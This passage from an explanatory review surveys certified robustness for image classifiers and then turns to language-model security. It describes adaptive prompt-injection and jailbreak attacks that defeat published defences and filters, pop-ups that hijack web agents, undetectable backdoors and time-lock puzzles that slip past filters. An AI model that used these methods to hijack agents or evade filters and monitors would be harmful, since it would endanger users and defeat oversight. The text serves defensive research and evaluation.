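Suppose σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01. Then Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) ≈ −2.33, so R ≈ 0.25 × 4.65 ≈ 1.16. If the attacker moves the picture by 1.0, A's share may drop from 99% to 63%, but A still wins the vote.

Earlier randomised defences failed because attackers could average over the randomness. Smoothing accounts for such averaging because its theorem is about the average itself. The theorem assumes nothing about f, which can be a network of any size or design. The formula cannot be improved without more information about f, because for any change longer than R, some classifier with the same vote shares would give a different answer.

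The main drawback is the amount of computation. Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and 100,000 more to find a lower bound on its share. Each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds on their hardware. Labelling it without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but g then gave no label for 12% of pictures because the vote was too close. An attacker can increase the number of unlabelled pictures by pushing the vote towards a tie.

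The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if every copy gets the same label, the largest radius this procedure can certify is 1.5σ with 100 copies, 3.2σ with 10,000 and 3.8σ with 100,000.

### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

In 2019 Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, with 67% accuracy on unaltered images. By early 2022 the best published figure for that radius was 57%. Progress was slow partly because the base classifier has to recognise images under heavy noise, so developers usually trained it on noisy images, which can lower its accuracy on unaltered ones.

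Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, avoided this training by cleaning each noisy copy before passing it to an ordinary classifier. They cleaned the copies with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove Gaussian noise. The two models together count as f, so the theorem still applies. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose to 71.1%, and accuracy on unaltered pictures rose to 82.8%. Diffusion models normally remove noise in hundreds of small steps, but a single step worked better. The researchers suspect that further steps destroy information about the original picture.

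Later papers improved on this method. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) reports gains at all the radii it tested, including a rise from 29.5% to 39.4% on ImageNet at radius 2.0. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) also reports better results than the 2022 method. The best figure at radius 0.5 is probably now somewhat above 71.1%.

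The developer must choose a noise level, and no single level works well at every radius. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses a second smoothed network to set the level for each picture. The proof requires the level to stay the same throughout the certified region, so the method certifies the level as well as the predicted class and keeps the smaller of the two radii. The table shows the ImageNet results with 10,000 noisy copies per picture.

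| Noise level | Unaltered | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| σ = 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Chosen per picture, with further training | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

The first row has a 0% because, with 10,000 copies, no radius above 3.2 × 0.5 = 1.6 can be certified, however robust the model is. Choosing the level for each picture gives one system that does reasonably well in every column, but every column has a fixed level that does better.

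### Following every allowed change through the network

Bound propagation calculates, layer by layer, a range that must contain each neuron's value for every allowed input. Take a network with two inputs, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.3, and let the attacker change each by up to 0.05. The first layer computes

u = x₁ − x₂ and v = x₁ + x₂ − 0.5,

and replaces negative results with zero, an operation called ReLU. The correct label's lead over its rival is v − u + 0.2.

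1. The inputs lie between 0.45 and 0.55 and between 0.25 and 0.35.
2. Therefore u lies between 0.10 and 0.30, and v between 0.20 and 0.40. Neither can be negative, so ReLU changes nothing.
3. The lead is at least 0.20 − 0.30 + 0.2 = 0.10. It is always positive, so no allowed change alters the label.

If the budget is 0.1, the same method gives a lead of between −0.1 and 0.7, so it cannot certify the input, but no adversarial example exists. Substituting the formulas for u and v gives a lead of 2x₂ − 0.3, which is never below 0.1. The method's lower bound is too low because it combines the smallest v, which needs x₁ = 0.4, with the largest u, which needs x₁ = 0.6. In a deep network, such errors build up from layer to layer.

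More precise verifiers keep a formula for each neuron in terms of the inputs, so x₁ cancels out here. When a neuron might be positive or negative, they enclose the bent ReLU function between straight lines, which reintroduces some error. Exact verifiers check both cases separately, but 50 such neurons can produce up to 2⁵⁰ combinations.

Exact methods for verifying robustness work only on fairly small networks. Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that no exact method had gone beyond networks with about 100,000 neuron outputs, and even those networks needed special training. The developers of α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, now say it can handle convolutional networks with millions of weights. By comparison, the diffusion model in the 2022 smoothing defence has 552 million weights.

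A developer can instead build a network that is easy to certify. A function f has Lipschitz constant K if moving its input by a distance r moves its output by at most K × r. If the sign of f(x) determines the label, then moving x by less than |f(x)|/K cannot change the label. Multiplying the constants of a network's layers gives an upper bound on K for the whole network. With 32 layers and a constant of 1.5 for each, this bound is about 430,000, so the radius it guarantees is negligible.

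Orthogonal layers, which only rotate or reflect their input, have a constant of exactly 1, so the product does not grow. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) found a way to keep layers orthogonal during training with little computation, and built ImageNet networks with up to two billion weights. The earlier networks in their comparison had fewer than 100 million. Their largest design certified 41.2% of pictures at a radius of 36/255 (about 0.14) and 22.4% at radius 1, where the 2022 smoothing method certifies 54.3%. Unlike smoothing's guarantee, LipNeXt's has no 0.1% chance of error and needs no noisy copies.

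### Do certificates make a model secure?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that certificates may currently offer "more security theater than actual security".

Part of their case is that a certificate shows that a classifier's answer is stable, but not that it is correct. As *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) points out, a classifier that gives every picture the same label is certified at every radius. An adversarial example can have a certificate too. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) measures the strength of an attack on a smoothed classifier by the radius within which the wrong label is certified. Cullen and colleagues conclude that a certificate cannot show whether someone has tampered with an input.

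That is true, but it matters less when the attacker is limited to the budget. Suppose a received picture has a certificate of radius 0.5, and an attacker has already altered it by less than that. The original then lies inside the certified region, so the model would have given it the same label. An attack that changed the label must therefore have altered the picture by at least 0.5. The objection is strongest when a user has no reason to believe the attacker respects the limit.

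Often there is no such reason. A radius of 0.5 lets an attacker change one colour value by 127 brightness levels, 1,000 values by about four levels each, or all 150,528 values in a typical ImageNet input by only a third of a level each. The ImageNet leaderboard in the previous section lets the attacker change every value by up to four levels, which can add up to an ℓ2 length of 6.1. The certified 71.1% and the leaderboard's 59.7% therefore measure protection against very different attackers. Rotating a picture slightly can take it far outside either limit.

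A proof that assumes exact arithmetic may not hold for a program that rounds numbers. Cullen and colleagues cite differential privacy, a mathematical method of protecting personal data, where researchers found attacks that exploited rounding. Sun and colleagues checked their proofs by computer, which should catch errors in the mathematics but not in the software that issues certificates.

Faster certificates can introduce another gap. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) replace most runs of the network with an approximate formula and report speedups of up to 494 times on small devices. They then calculate a confidence bound from random samples of the approximation. This bound accounts for sampling error, but not for the difference between the approximation and the real network. The certificate's reliability therefore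 depends on their separate theoretical justification for the approximation.

Attackers can also use a certificate to save time, because they can skip the region it shows to contain no adversarial examples. Cullen and colleagues recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. This would help little against a white-box attacker, who can run the certification procedure on a copy of the model. A certificate only makes it easier to find adversarial examples outside the certified radius.

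None of these criticisms lets an attacker succeed within the terms of a correct certificate. The 49% from 2019 did not need remeasuring when AutoAttack appeared, and stronger attacks in future won't lower it. Few claims about the defences in the earlier sections can be made as confidently. Cullen and colleagues accept that a partial guarantee is an improvement, but worry that the word "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other precautions. Anyone advertising a certificate therefore has good reason to state the radius, the norm and the model's ordinary accuracy.

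### Does geometry make adversarial examples inevitable?

In *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) proved that for some kinds of data every classifier has adversarial examples almost everywhere. In one version of the proof, they treat a picture made of n numbers between 0 and 1 as a point in an n-dimensional cube. They make two assumptions about a label such as "cat".

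- The classifier gives this label to at most half of the cube. At most one label can fail this condition.
- Cat pictures are not too concentrated. Their probability density is nowhere more than U times that of uniform random noise.

A high-dimensional cube has the surprising property that almost all of it lies close to any region that fills half of it. The points that the classifier does *not* label "cat" fill at least half, so most points have one nearby. The chance that a random cat picture gets the right label and has no adversarial example within an ℓ2 distance ε is therefore at most

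U × (1 − Φ(√(2π) × ε)).

If cat pictures were spread evenly over the cube, U would be 1 and the bound for ε = 1 would be about 0.6%. At least 99% of cat pictures would then either be misclassified already or have an adversarial example within a distance of 1. This holds for any number of dimensions, and a distance of 1 is small when there are many. For a picture with 3,072 numbers, opposite corners of the cube are about 55 apart.

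Real pictures, however, are extremely concentrated, since random noise almost never looks like a cat. If cat pictures fill a fraction 10^−1000 of the cube, then U is at least 10^1000 and the bound is vacuous until ε reaches about 27. At a distance of 27.7, the attacker can turn any picture of this size a uniform grey, so the theorem does not rule out robustness to the smaller changes that matter.

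Smoothing provides an independent check. If at least 71% of ImageNet photographs have a certificate at radius 0.5, adversarial examples cannot exist for nearly every photograph at that distance. The geometric theorem rules out a defence that works for every possible data distribution, but it does not rule out useful defences for photographs unless someone shows that photographs are much less concentrated than they appear.

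### When accuracy and robustness conflict

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures in practice. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) gave an example in which some loss is unavoidable. They constructed data with two labels, +1 and −1, and two kinds of input.

- One strong input equals the correct label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise.
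- Each of d weak inputs is random noise with standard deviation 1, shifted very slightly towards the correct label. The average shift is η.

With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak input is almost useless, but a classifier that adds all of them up is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every input by 2η = 0.06 can reverse the direction of all the weak inputs, making the classifier wrong 99.9% of the time.

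No other classifier can avoid the problem. After the attack, an input with label +1 and a correct strong input looks exactly like an unaltered input with label −1 whose strong input is misleading. Misleading cases make up 5% of unaltered data. A classifier with 99% accuracy can get at most 1% of all inputs wrong, so it must answer −1 in at least four fifths of these cases. It then gives the same wrong answer for at least four fifths of the attacked inputs that look like them. In general, if the strong input is correct with probability p and the classifier's error rate is δ, its robust accuracy is at most

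δ × p / (1 − p),

which here is 0.01 × 0.95 / 0.05 = 19%.

A useful defence still exists for this data, because a classifier that uses only the strong input has 95% accuracy with or without the attack. The theorem rules out only the combination of near-perfect accuracy and robustness, and only for data in which the last few points of accuracy depend on patterns that the attacker can reverse. Experiments are needed to find out how far photographs are like this. The theorem shows that a loss of accuracy can be a property of the data, but a developer cannot use it to determine whether a particular network has lost more accuracy than necessary.

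### Detection as a shortcut

Tramèr (2021) showed in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that, if computing time is ignored, detecting an adversarial example is not much easier than labelling it correctly, even though a detector can refuse to answer.

Suppose a detector labels an unaltered picture x correctly, and either labels correctly or refuses to label every altered version of x within a distance ε. We can then use it to build a classifier that never refuses and is robust to changes up to ε/2.

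1. Receive a picture z, which an attacker has moved up to ε/2 away from x.
2. Search all pictures within ε/2 of z for one that the detector accepts. At least one exists, because x itself is in this region.
3. Return the detector's label for the accepted picture. That picture is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the detector's guarantee applies and the label is correct.

The proof assumes only that a robust detector exists, and it holds for any distance measure that behaves like ordinary distance, including ℓ2 and ℓ∞. But the resulting classifier is too slow to use, because the search in the second step has to check far too many allowed versions of even a small picture.

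It is useful for checking claims. Suppose a paper reports an ImageNet detector with 90% robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255. If the claim is true, a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255 exists, although the best on the leaderboard has 59.7%. The designers have either made a huge advance in robust classification, the problem they were trying to avoid, or tested their detector with a weak attack. The second explanation is much more likely, because detectors have repeatedly failed under adaptive attack. Tramèr found claims of this kind for most of the published detectors he examined.

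The result shows that letting a classifier refuse to answer does not remove the underlying difficulty of finding a robust way to separate the labels. Useful detectors are still possible. A fast detector could exist even if every equally robust classifier is impossibly slow, and a detector that claims only modest robustness is consistent with the result.

### Limits that rest on cryptography

Some results assume, as most security proofs in cryptography do, that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any realistic computer. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses such assumptions. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone builds into a model during training and can trigger later.

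Their general construction uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The dishonest trainer adds a test to an ordinary classifier so that the model changes its answer if some of the finest details of an input form a valid signature for the rest of it. The trainer can sign any input by altering those details slightly. Anyone else who found an input on which the altered and original models disagree would have forged a signature, which is assumed to be infeasible.

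A buyer who can only send queries therefore cannot distinguish a robust classifier from one with an adversarial example near every input. Someone who could read the weights might notice a signature test this crude. For some simple types of network, however, the researchers used other hardness assumptions to build backdoors that even someone with the weights and the training data cannot detect.

This result rules out accepting a model from an untrusted supplier just because it passed every test. It doesn't rule out robust models or affect developers who control their own training, and a buyer can still change how the model runs. The smoothing theorem holds for any classifier, including one with a backdoor, so a buyer who adds noise to the input and takes a vote still gets a valid certificate. The noise would almost certainly destroy a signature hidden in fine details. A larger trigger, such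 as a bright sticker, could still work because it changes the input by more than the certified radius.

A more recent result concerns filters, which are programs that check the text entering or leaving a language model and block anything harmful. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some language models no efficient filter on prompts can work. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which hide a message until someone has done a set amount of computation. A model with enough computing power to open the puzzle can read a harmful request that stays hidden from a filter with less. The proof also covers puzzles disguised as innocent text, so the filter must either let the harmful request through or block harmless ones that look the same.

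The theorem applies only if the cryptographic assumption holds, the filter has less computing power than the model, and the model can extract and solve the puzzle. The models constructed for the proof meet the last condition, but a given commercial model may not. The result therefore rules out a low-compute filter that protects every possible model, but not a filter that stops most attacks on a particular product. As models become more capable, they are more likely to meet the puzzle condition, and developers who use small filters to save money create the gap in computing power that the proof assumes. The proof does not apply to restrictions on what a system may do after its model has been fooled, since those don't depend on recognising a harmful prompt.

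## Did the same pattern recur with language models?

Most published defences for language models have failed in the same way as early defences for image classifiers. They stopped the attacks their designers tried but failed against attacks designed specifically against them. Researchers had known for years from work on images that defences need to be tested against such attacks.

Much of the evidence concerns agents, here meaning language models that can use tools such as an email account or a web browser. An agent reads text written by strangers as part of its work, so a prompt injection in that text can cause it to make a payment or leak a file.

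### Eight defences on two small agents

In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested eight defences on 100 cases. They used two agents built on small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B, and gave the attacker white-box access. The attack succeeded more than 50% of the time against every defence.

The methods closely resemble those that worked on images. The basic attack adds a string of text to the injected instruction and adjusts the string until the agent is likely to begin the attacker's action. If a detector screens the incoming text, the attacker lowers a combined loss,

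α · L_attack + (1 − α) · L_detect.

The first term falls as the agent becomes more likely to obey, and the second falls as the detector becomes more likely to classify the text as harmless. α sets the balance between the two. Carlini and Wagner had defeated image detectors in 2017 with the same idea of attacking both models at once. One detector flagged 61% of the original injections. After the attack was adapted to that detector, it flagged only 1% on the Vicuna agent and 10% on the Llama agent.

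Another defence paraphrases incoming text, which disrupts an attack string that depends on its exact text. The attacker therefore looks for a second string that the paraphraser will turn into the first.

The Llama results are more convincing than the Vicuna results. On the undefended Llama agent, the original attack succeeded only 9% of the time, while the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time with defences in place. On the undefended Vicuna agent, the original attack already succeeded 56% of the time, so an adaptive success rate above 50% shows that the defences did little, but not that the attack became much stronger.

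### Twelve defences from four families

In October 2025, a larger study, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), attacked twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Its attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the study later appeared at USENIX Security, a leading security conference.

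- **Prompting defences** add text to what the model reads. Spotlighting marks off trusted text from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an adaptive attack exceeded 95% against both. A third defence, RPO, uses optimisation to find a prompt that protects against jailbreaks. Attacks on it succeeded 98% of the time.
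- **Training on known attacks** teaches the model to resist examples that the developer has collected or generated. MetaSecAlign had a reported attack success rate of 2%, which rose to 96%. Attacks on Circuit Breakers succeeded 100% of the time, and attacks on StruQ worked in every case that the researchers tried.
- **Filters** are separate models that inspect text and block what looks dangerous. Attacks got past Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor at least 90% of the time, and past PIGuard 71% of the time.
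- **Secret-knowledge defences** rely on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats a failure to repeat it as a sign of an injection. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the incoming text is probably giving the orders.

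Both secret-knowledge defences failed even though neither secret leaked. Against Data Sentinel, the attacker redefined the task in a way that still let the model repeat the key. The model then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as an undefended model. An attack that used no knowledge of MELON succeeded 76% of the time. The rate rose to 95% when the attacker knew how MELON worked and could use injected text to instruct the agent to act only during the real request.

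### Four kinds of attacker

All of these attacks run a loop that proposes a text, scores the result and uses the most promising attempts to propose better ones. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop in four ways and, for each defence, chose the one that seemed most likely to work.

The gradient attack calculates which changes to the text should help it succeed. The researchers consider such methods unreliable for language models and used one only against RPO, where it succeeded 96% of the time.

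In the reinforcement learning attack, a language model plays the attacker and receives the methodology section of the paper that proposed the defence. It makes five attempts in a row, seeing the target's response and a score after each. Training then adjusts the model's weights to favour attempts that scored well, over 32 such sessions for each case.

The search attack works without changing the attacker's weights. One language model rewrites earlier attempts, and another scores the results from 1 to 10. The program keeps a varied collection of the best ones and stops after 800 queries to the target.

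The last kind of attacker was human. More than 500 people entered an online competition with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Entrants scored more points for shorter attacks.

These attacks did not require a new idea. The researchers looked through the texts that the search attack produced and did not notice any completely new strategy. The original evaluations had mostly used fixed lists of old attacks, or general-purpose attacks with little computing power and no adaptation. Nasr and colleagues call this testing "strictly *worse*" than the testing of image defences a decade earlier.

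### What a 96% success rate means

The search attack's 96% success rate is the share of tasks for which it found at least one working text within 800 queries, not the share of attempts that worked. In the human competition, the researchers counted individual submissions, and often fewer than one in ten succeeded, although people eventually beat every challenge.

AgentDojo, a simulated office and travel environment for testing agents, lets researchers compare the same attack with and without each defence. The fixed attack in the table is a standard template that comes with AgentDojo. Gemini is Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5 Mini is a small OpenAI model.

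| Defence | Gemini, fixed attack | Gemini, search attack | GPT-5 Mini, search attack | Ordinary tasks completed by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |
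| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |

(For Protect AI, the researchers left out some tasks that an attacker could not have completed, so its success rates are not exactly comparable.)

The fixed attack succeeded 0% of the time on GPT-5 Mini against every defence in the table and with no defence. Anyone who tested a new defence with that model and attack would have measured perfect robustness, even if the defence did nothing.

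Similarly, the 1% figure for Spotlighting comes from combining it with MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections. Without Spotlighting, the fixed attack succeeded on that model only 5% of the time. On Gemini, Spotlighting lowered the rate from 30% to 28%.

The training behind MetaSecAlign did more, reducing the fixed attack's success rate from 35% on the ordinary Llama model it started from to 5%. But it reduced the search attack's success rate only from 100% to 96%. The median number of queries needed for a successful search rose from 14 to 37, a small increase in the attacker's work.

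The PIGuard filter gave the most protection on Gemini, but with it the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks. Nasr and colleagues doubt that such filters would keep their apparent robustness if developers tuned them to raise an acceptable number of false alarms. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

The researchers chose the twelve defences to cover a range of techniques. They left out designs in which the agent commits to a plan before it reads any untrusted text, because the design itself would block the attack in most of their scenarios, though such designs suit only some tasks. The result is therefore evidence only about defences that rely on a model to recognise or resist an attack. A later section covers defences outside the model.

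### People against automated search

Simple programs find adversarial examples for image classifiers far better than people do, but people still have some advantage in attacking language models. In the 29 scenarios that both the competition and the search attack covered, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search attack succeeded 69% of the time.

This comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them could try each scenario and the search ran only once. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search. A skilled person and the search were therefore roughly equal, and the 100% came from combining many people's ideas. Running the search several times might narrow the gap, since its results varied a lot between runs.

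Nasr and colleagues advise designers to spend time trying to break their own defences by hand. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) reports attacking his own detectors on a small scale. One detector caught 19 of 20 attacks, but none after he rewrote them using his knowledge of how it scores text. In a separate trial, an attack designed to evade another detector got past it every time, but the full set of detectors caught all 20 attempts. Because that attack targeted only one detector, the trial doesn't show how the full set would do against an attacker who adapted to all of it.

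### Pop-ups that fool web agents

Some agents decide where to click on a web page by looking at screenshots. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) placed pop-ups on copies of ten websites. Each pop-up looked like an ordinary notice, such as a session-expiry message, but its button led to a harmless stand-in for an unsafe download, a fake sign-in page or a permission request. The button's destination was in the page's code but did not appear on the screen.

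The tests covered ten defences for agents that see only the screenshot and eleven for agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and fields. A language model rewrote each attack pop-up in response to the defence, with at most ten trials. The attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average against both kinds of agent.

Adaptation explains little of that average. The original pop-ups already fooled the undefended agents 92% and 89% of the time, and most of the defences made almost no difference even to those. The evidence about adaptation comes from the few defences that worked at first:

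| Defence | Kind of agent | Original pop-ups | Adapted pop-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard, which inspects the screenshot | Screenshot only | 24% | 78% |
| SnapGuard | With page elements | 16% | 81% |
| DeAction, which checks each action against the user's task | Screenshot only | 61% | 88% |
| DeAction | With page elements | 70% | 74% |
| Examples of cautious reasoning in the prompt | Screenshot only | 37% | 70% |

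SnapGuard's early success was partly accidental, because most of its alarms came from a check on image complexity that the test pages' plain borders happened to trigger. DeAction remained more effective on the second kind of agent, but it raised alarms in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages.

The researchers then retrained one detector on their own attack pages. The attack success rate fell to 0%, but false alarms on harmless pop-ups rose from 1% to 39% for one kind of agent and to 77% for the other. The detector seems to have learned to flag pop-ups in general. The 0% also appears to apply only to the original attack pages, since the success rates reported before retraining are those for the unadapted attack.

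These results come mainly from one 8-billion-parameter model, which served as both the agent and the attacker. The adapted pages also worked on two other models without further changes, with average success rates between 84% and 95%, so the weakness isn't limited to that model.

### When more training attacks give a weaker agent

Nasr and colleagues compare the failed training defences with early attempts to train image classifiers on fixed or weak attacks. Adversarial training on images needs new attacks generated during training. Agent developers more often run an automated attacker first, save every attack that works and then train the agent on those attacks. The obvious improvement is to use an attacker that succeeds more often.

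He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *PIPETTE* that training an agent on attacks from a more successful attack tool can leave it weaker than training it on attacks from a less successful one. They ran two published tools against the same small model, Qwen3-4B. PISmith succeeded 68.75% of the time and RL-Hammer 33.39%. Zorz (2026), in an article on the study, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that PISmith collected 7,132 working attacks on 560 practice tasks and RL-Hammer collected 4,282. The researchers trained one copy of the agent on each collection and then tested both copies against three unfamiliar attacks. In the worst case, attackers hijacked the agent trained on PISmith's attacks 47.5% of the time and the one trained on RL-Hammer's 27.5% of the time.

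The way these tools learn gives a likely explanation. The tool proposes a group of attacks on a task, and each receives a reward r of 1 if it works and 0 if it does not. Training then makes each attack more or less likely according to

A = (r − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Suppose two attacks out of eight succeed. The average is 0.25, the standard deviation is about 0.43, and both successes get a score of about 1.7. One of them may be a new trick and the other a rewording of an old one, but the formula treats them equally. The tool already produces the old trick often, so that trick collects most of the reward and crowds out the rest.

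Both tools encourage variety, but they measure it by differences in wording. RL-Hammer could satisfy its measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. An agent trained on the resulting attacks may see thousands of versions of a few tricks and learn to resist only those.

The experiment is small. The 47.5% and 27.5% are 19 and 11 of 40 tasks, and the researchers had chosen all 40 because simple attacks had already worked on them. Zorz reports the same pattern in three of the four set-ups the team tried. That is reasonable evidence that the number of successful attacks is a poor measure of training data, but it doesn't show how large the effect usually is.

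PIPETTE, the researchers' own method, breaks successful attacks into reusable components and gives an extra reward for a success that the known components cannot explain. It also trains the agent to ignore the injected instruction and continue the user's task, because an agent that stops whenever something looks suspicious would also have a low attack success rate. Across three models, attackers who could revise their text over about 250 tries succeeded on at most 10% of the 40 tasks. The trained Qwen3-4B agent completed 65% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than the original's 62%.

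These results under adaptive attack are better than those of any of the twelve defences in the 2025 study, but the tasks and attackers were different, and PIPETTE's designers did the testing. They also left out gradient attacks because they judged that these do not directly apply to an agent that alternates between writing text and using tools. Given the history of image defences, there is good reason to wait until outsiders have tried to break PIPETTE before relying on the figure.

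### Why testing is harder than it was for images

**Text cannot be changed in small steps.** An attacker can raise a pixel from 0.43 to 0.438 and use the gradient to predict the effect. A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, with no intermediate values between them. The gradient describes the effect of a tiny change that the attacker cannot make, so the attacker can use it only as a rough guide to which replacements to try. GCG, the best-known gradient attack on language models, makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in total, to find a string of 20 tokens. By comparison, Mądry and colleagues attacked a photograph with 7 or 20 gradient steps.

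Attackers also have to optimise a substitute for what they want, commonly the probability that the model begins its answer with words of agreement. Zhan and colleagues found that this substitute can overstate or understate an attack's success. When the model had been fine-tuned on attacks as a defence, the agent often produced the intended opening without carrying out the attacker's action. Another attack rarely produced the exact opening but often succeeded, because the agent began with different words that meant the same thing.

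For images, an agreed budget settles which attacks count. Language models have no such budget, so researchers can't easily say which attacks should count. Rando and colleagues give the example of a user who pastes in harmful text and asks the model to repeat it. The output is harmful, but the user learns nothing from it.

Rando and colleagues report that many of the language models used to judge harmfulness count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it contains nothing dangerous. If a defence filters outputs with a model much like the judge, the two will also miss the same harmful answers, and the defence will get a nearly perfect score. Human judges are only a partial solution, since someone without expertise can't tell whether dangerous instructions would work.

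Automated attackers also exploit weak scoring. In one experiment by Nasr and colleagues, the reinforcement learning attacker learned to repeat a phrase many times, which made the target likely to echo it. This earned a high score but revealed nothing important about the defence. The researchers therefore checked all their reported attacks by hand.

Prompt injection is easier to judge than a jailbreak, because a program can check whether the agent sent an email or deleted a file. These checks aren't fully reliable, and human judges had to settle some disputed results in the competition. Rando and colleagues add that realistic test environments take a lot of work to extend.

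Many important models are closed, and their developers update them without notice. If a published attack later stops working, researchers cannot tell whether the developer fixed the underlying weakness or only blocked the text of that attack. Outside testers also see only the whole system, which may include filters on the model's input and output.

### Is the field making any progress?

*Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, a position paper by Rando and colleagues published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, argues that the problems language models pose are harder to define, solve and evaluate than earlier ones. It draws on six research areas, including jailbreaks and prompt injection. Unlearning, the removal of something from a trained model, shows the change most clearly. The original goal was a model indistinguishable from one that had never trained on a particular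 example. Researchers could define this precisely, and exact solutions exist. With language models, the goal is often to remove a whole subject, such as knowledge of biological weapons, while keeping the rest of biology. Nobody can say exactly which training examples carry that knowledge, and retraining a large model without them would cost too much to serve as a check.

Attackers have also become stronger in some of these areas. Developers who want to release a model's weights and still prevent misuse need a defence that withstands someone who can retrain the model as well as choose its input. This attack would be trivial against an image classifier, since anyone who can retrain the classifier can make it inaccurate.

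Rando and colleagues also answer four objections, including that newer models seem harder to attack and that researchers have stopped simplifying their problems.

- Preventing jailbreaks may be easier than classifying images correctly, because some outputs are wrong in every context. Rando and colleagues reply that a user can split a harmful request into innocent questions, so it is hard even to define what the model must never produce. They add that some defences that look for harmful content inside the model have already failed, as similar image detectors did.
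- Layers of safeguards around a model may reduce failures enough in practice. Rando and colleagues accept that these layers protect users, but object that complex and secret systems prevent outsiders from testing them properly.

The third claim, about evaluation, has the strongest support. Nasr et al. showed that designers' tests had missed weaknesses in twelve defences, and the web-agent study found the same fault in tests of other defences. Carlini and Tramèr co-wrote both the Nasr study and the position paper, so those two works are not independent. But neither took part in the studies by Zhan et al., Zhang et al. and He et al., which also found that results against familiar attacks were a poor measure of robustness.

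This evidence does not fully support the title. Unreliable tests can hide progress as well as failure, and Rando and colleagues themselves say that poor evaluation makes progress hard to track. There are also signs of improvement under the same adaptive attack. Without any added defence, the search succeeded on 100% of tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro and on 75% with GPT-5 Mini. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would raise the second figure, but they did not test this. The next section considers whether commercial models are becoming harder to attack.

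Rando and colleagues recommend that each paper state whether it aims to expose a real security problem or to advance scientific understanding. For the second aim, they favour narrow problems with formal definitions, such as a jailbreak in which the attacker may add only a prefix of fixed length. Such problems would let researchers compare defences from year to year, as the budget of 8/255 has done for images. A defence that solved the prefix problem could still fail against an attacker who writes a longer text.

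## Are deployed language models getting harder to attack?

By late 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, had found a way past the safeguards of every model it had examined. The strongest argument that defences are improving is that this now takes more work. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get the older one to answer a wide range of harmful questions about biology, and more than 7 hours to do the same with the newer one.

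Part of the difference arose because the 10-minute attack used a publicly known weakness, while the 7-hour attack required a new one. Even so, the newer model resisted the easy methods, and AISI expects a novice would need far longer than its experts did.

### Attempts, hours and money

The simplest measure of effort is the chance of success after k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, that chance is

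1 − (1 − p)^k.

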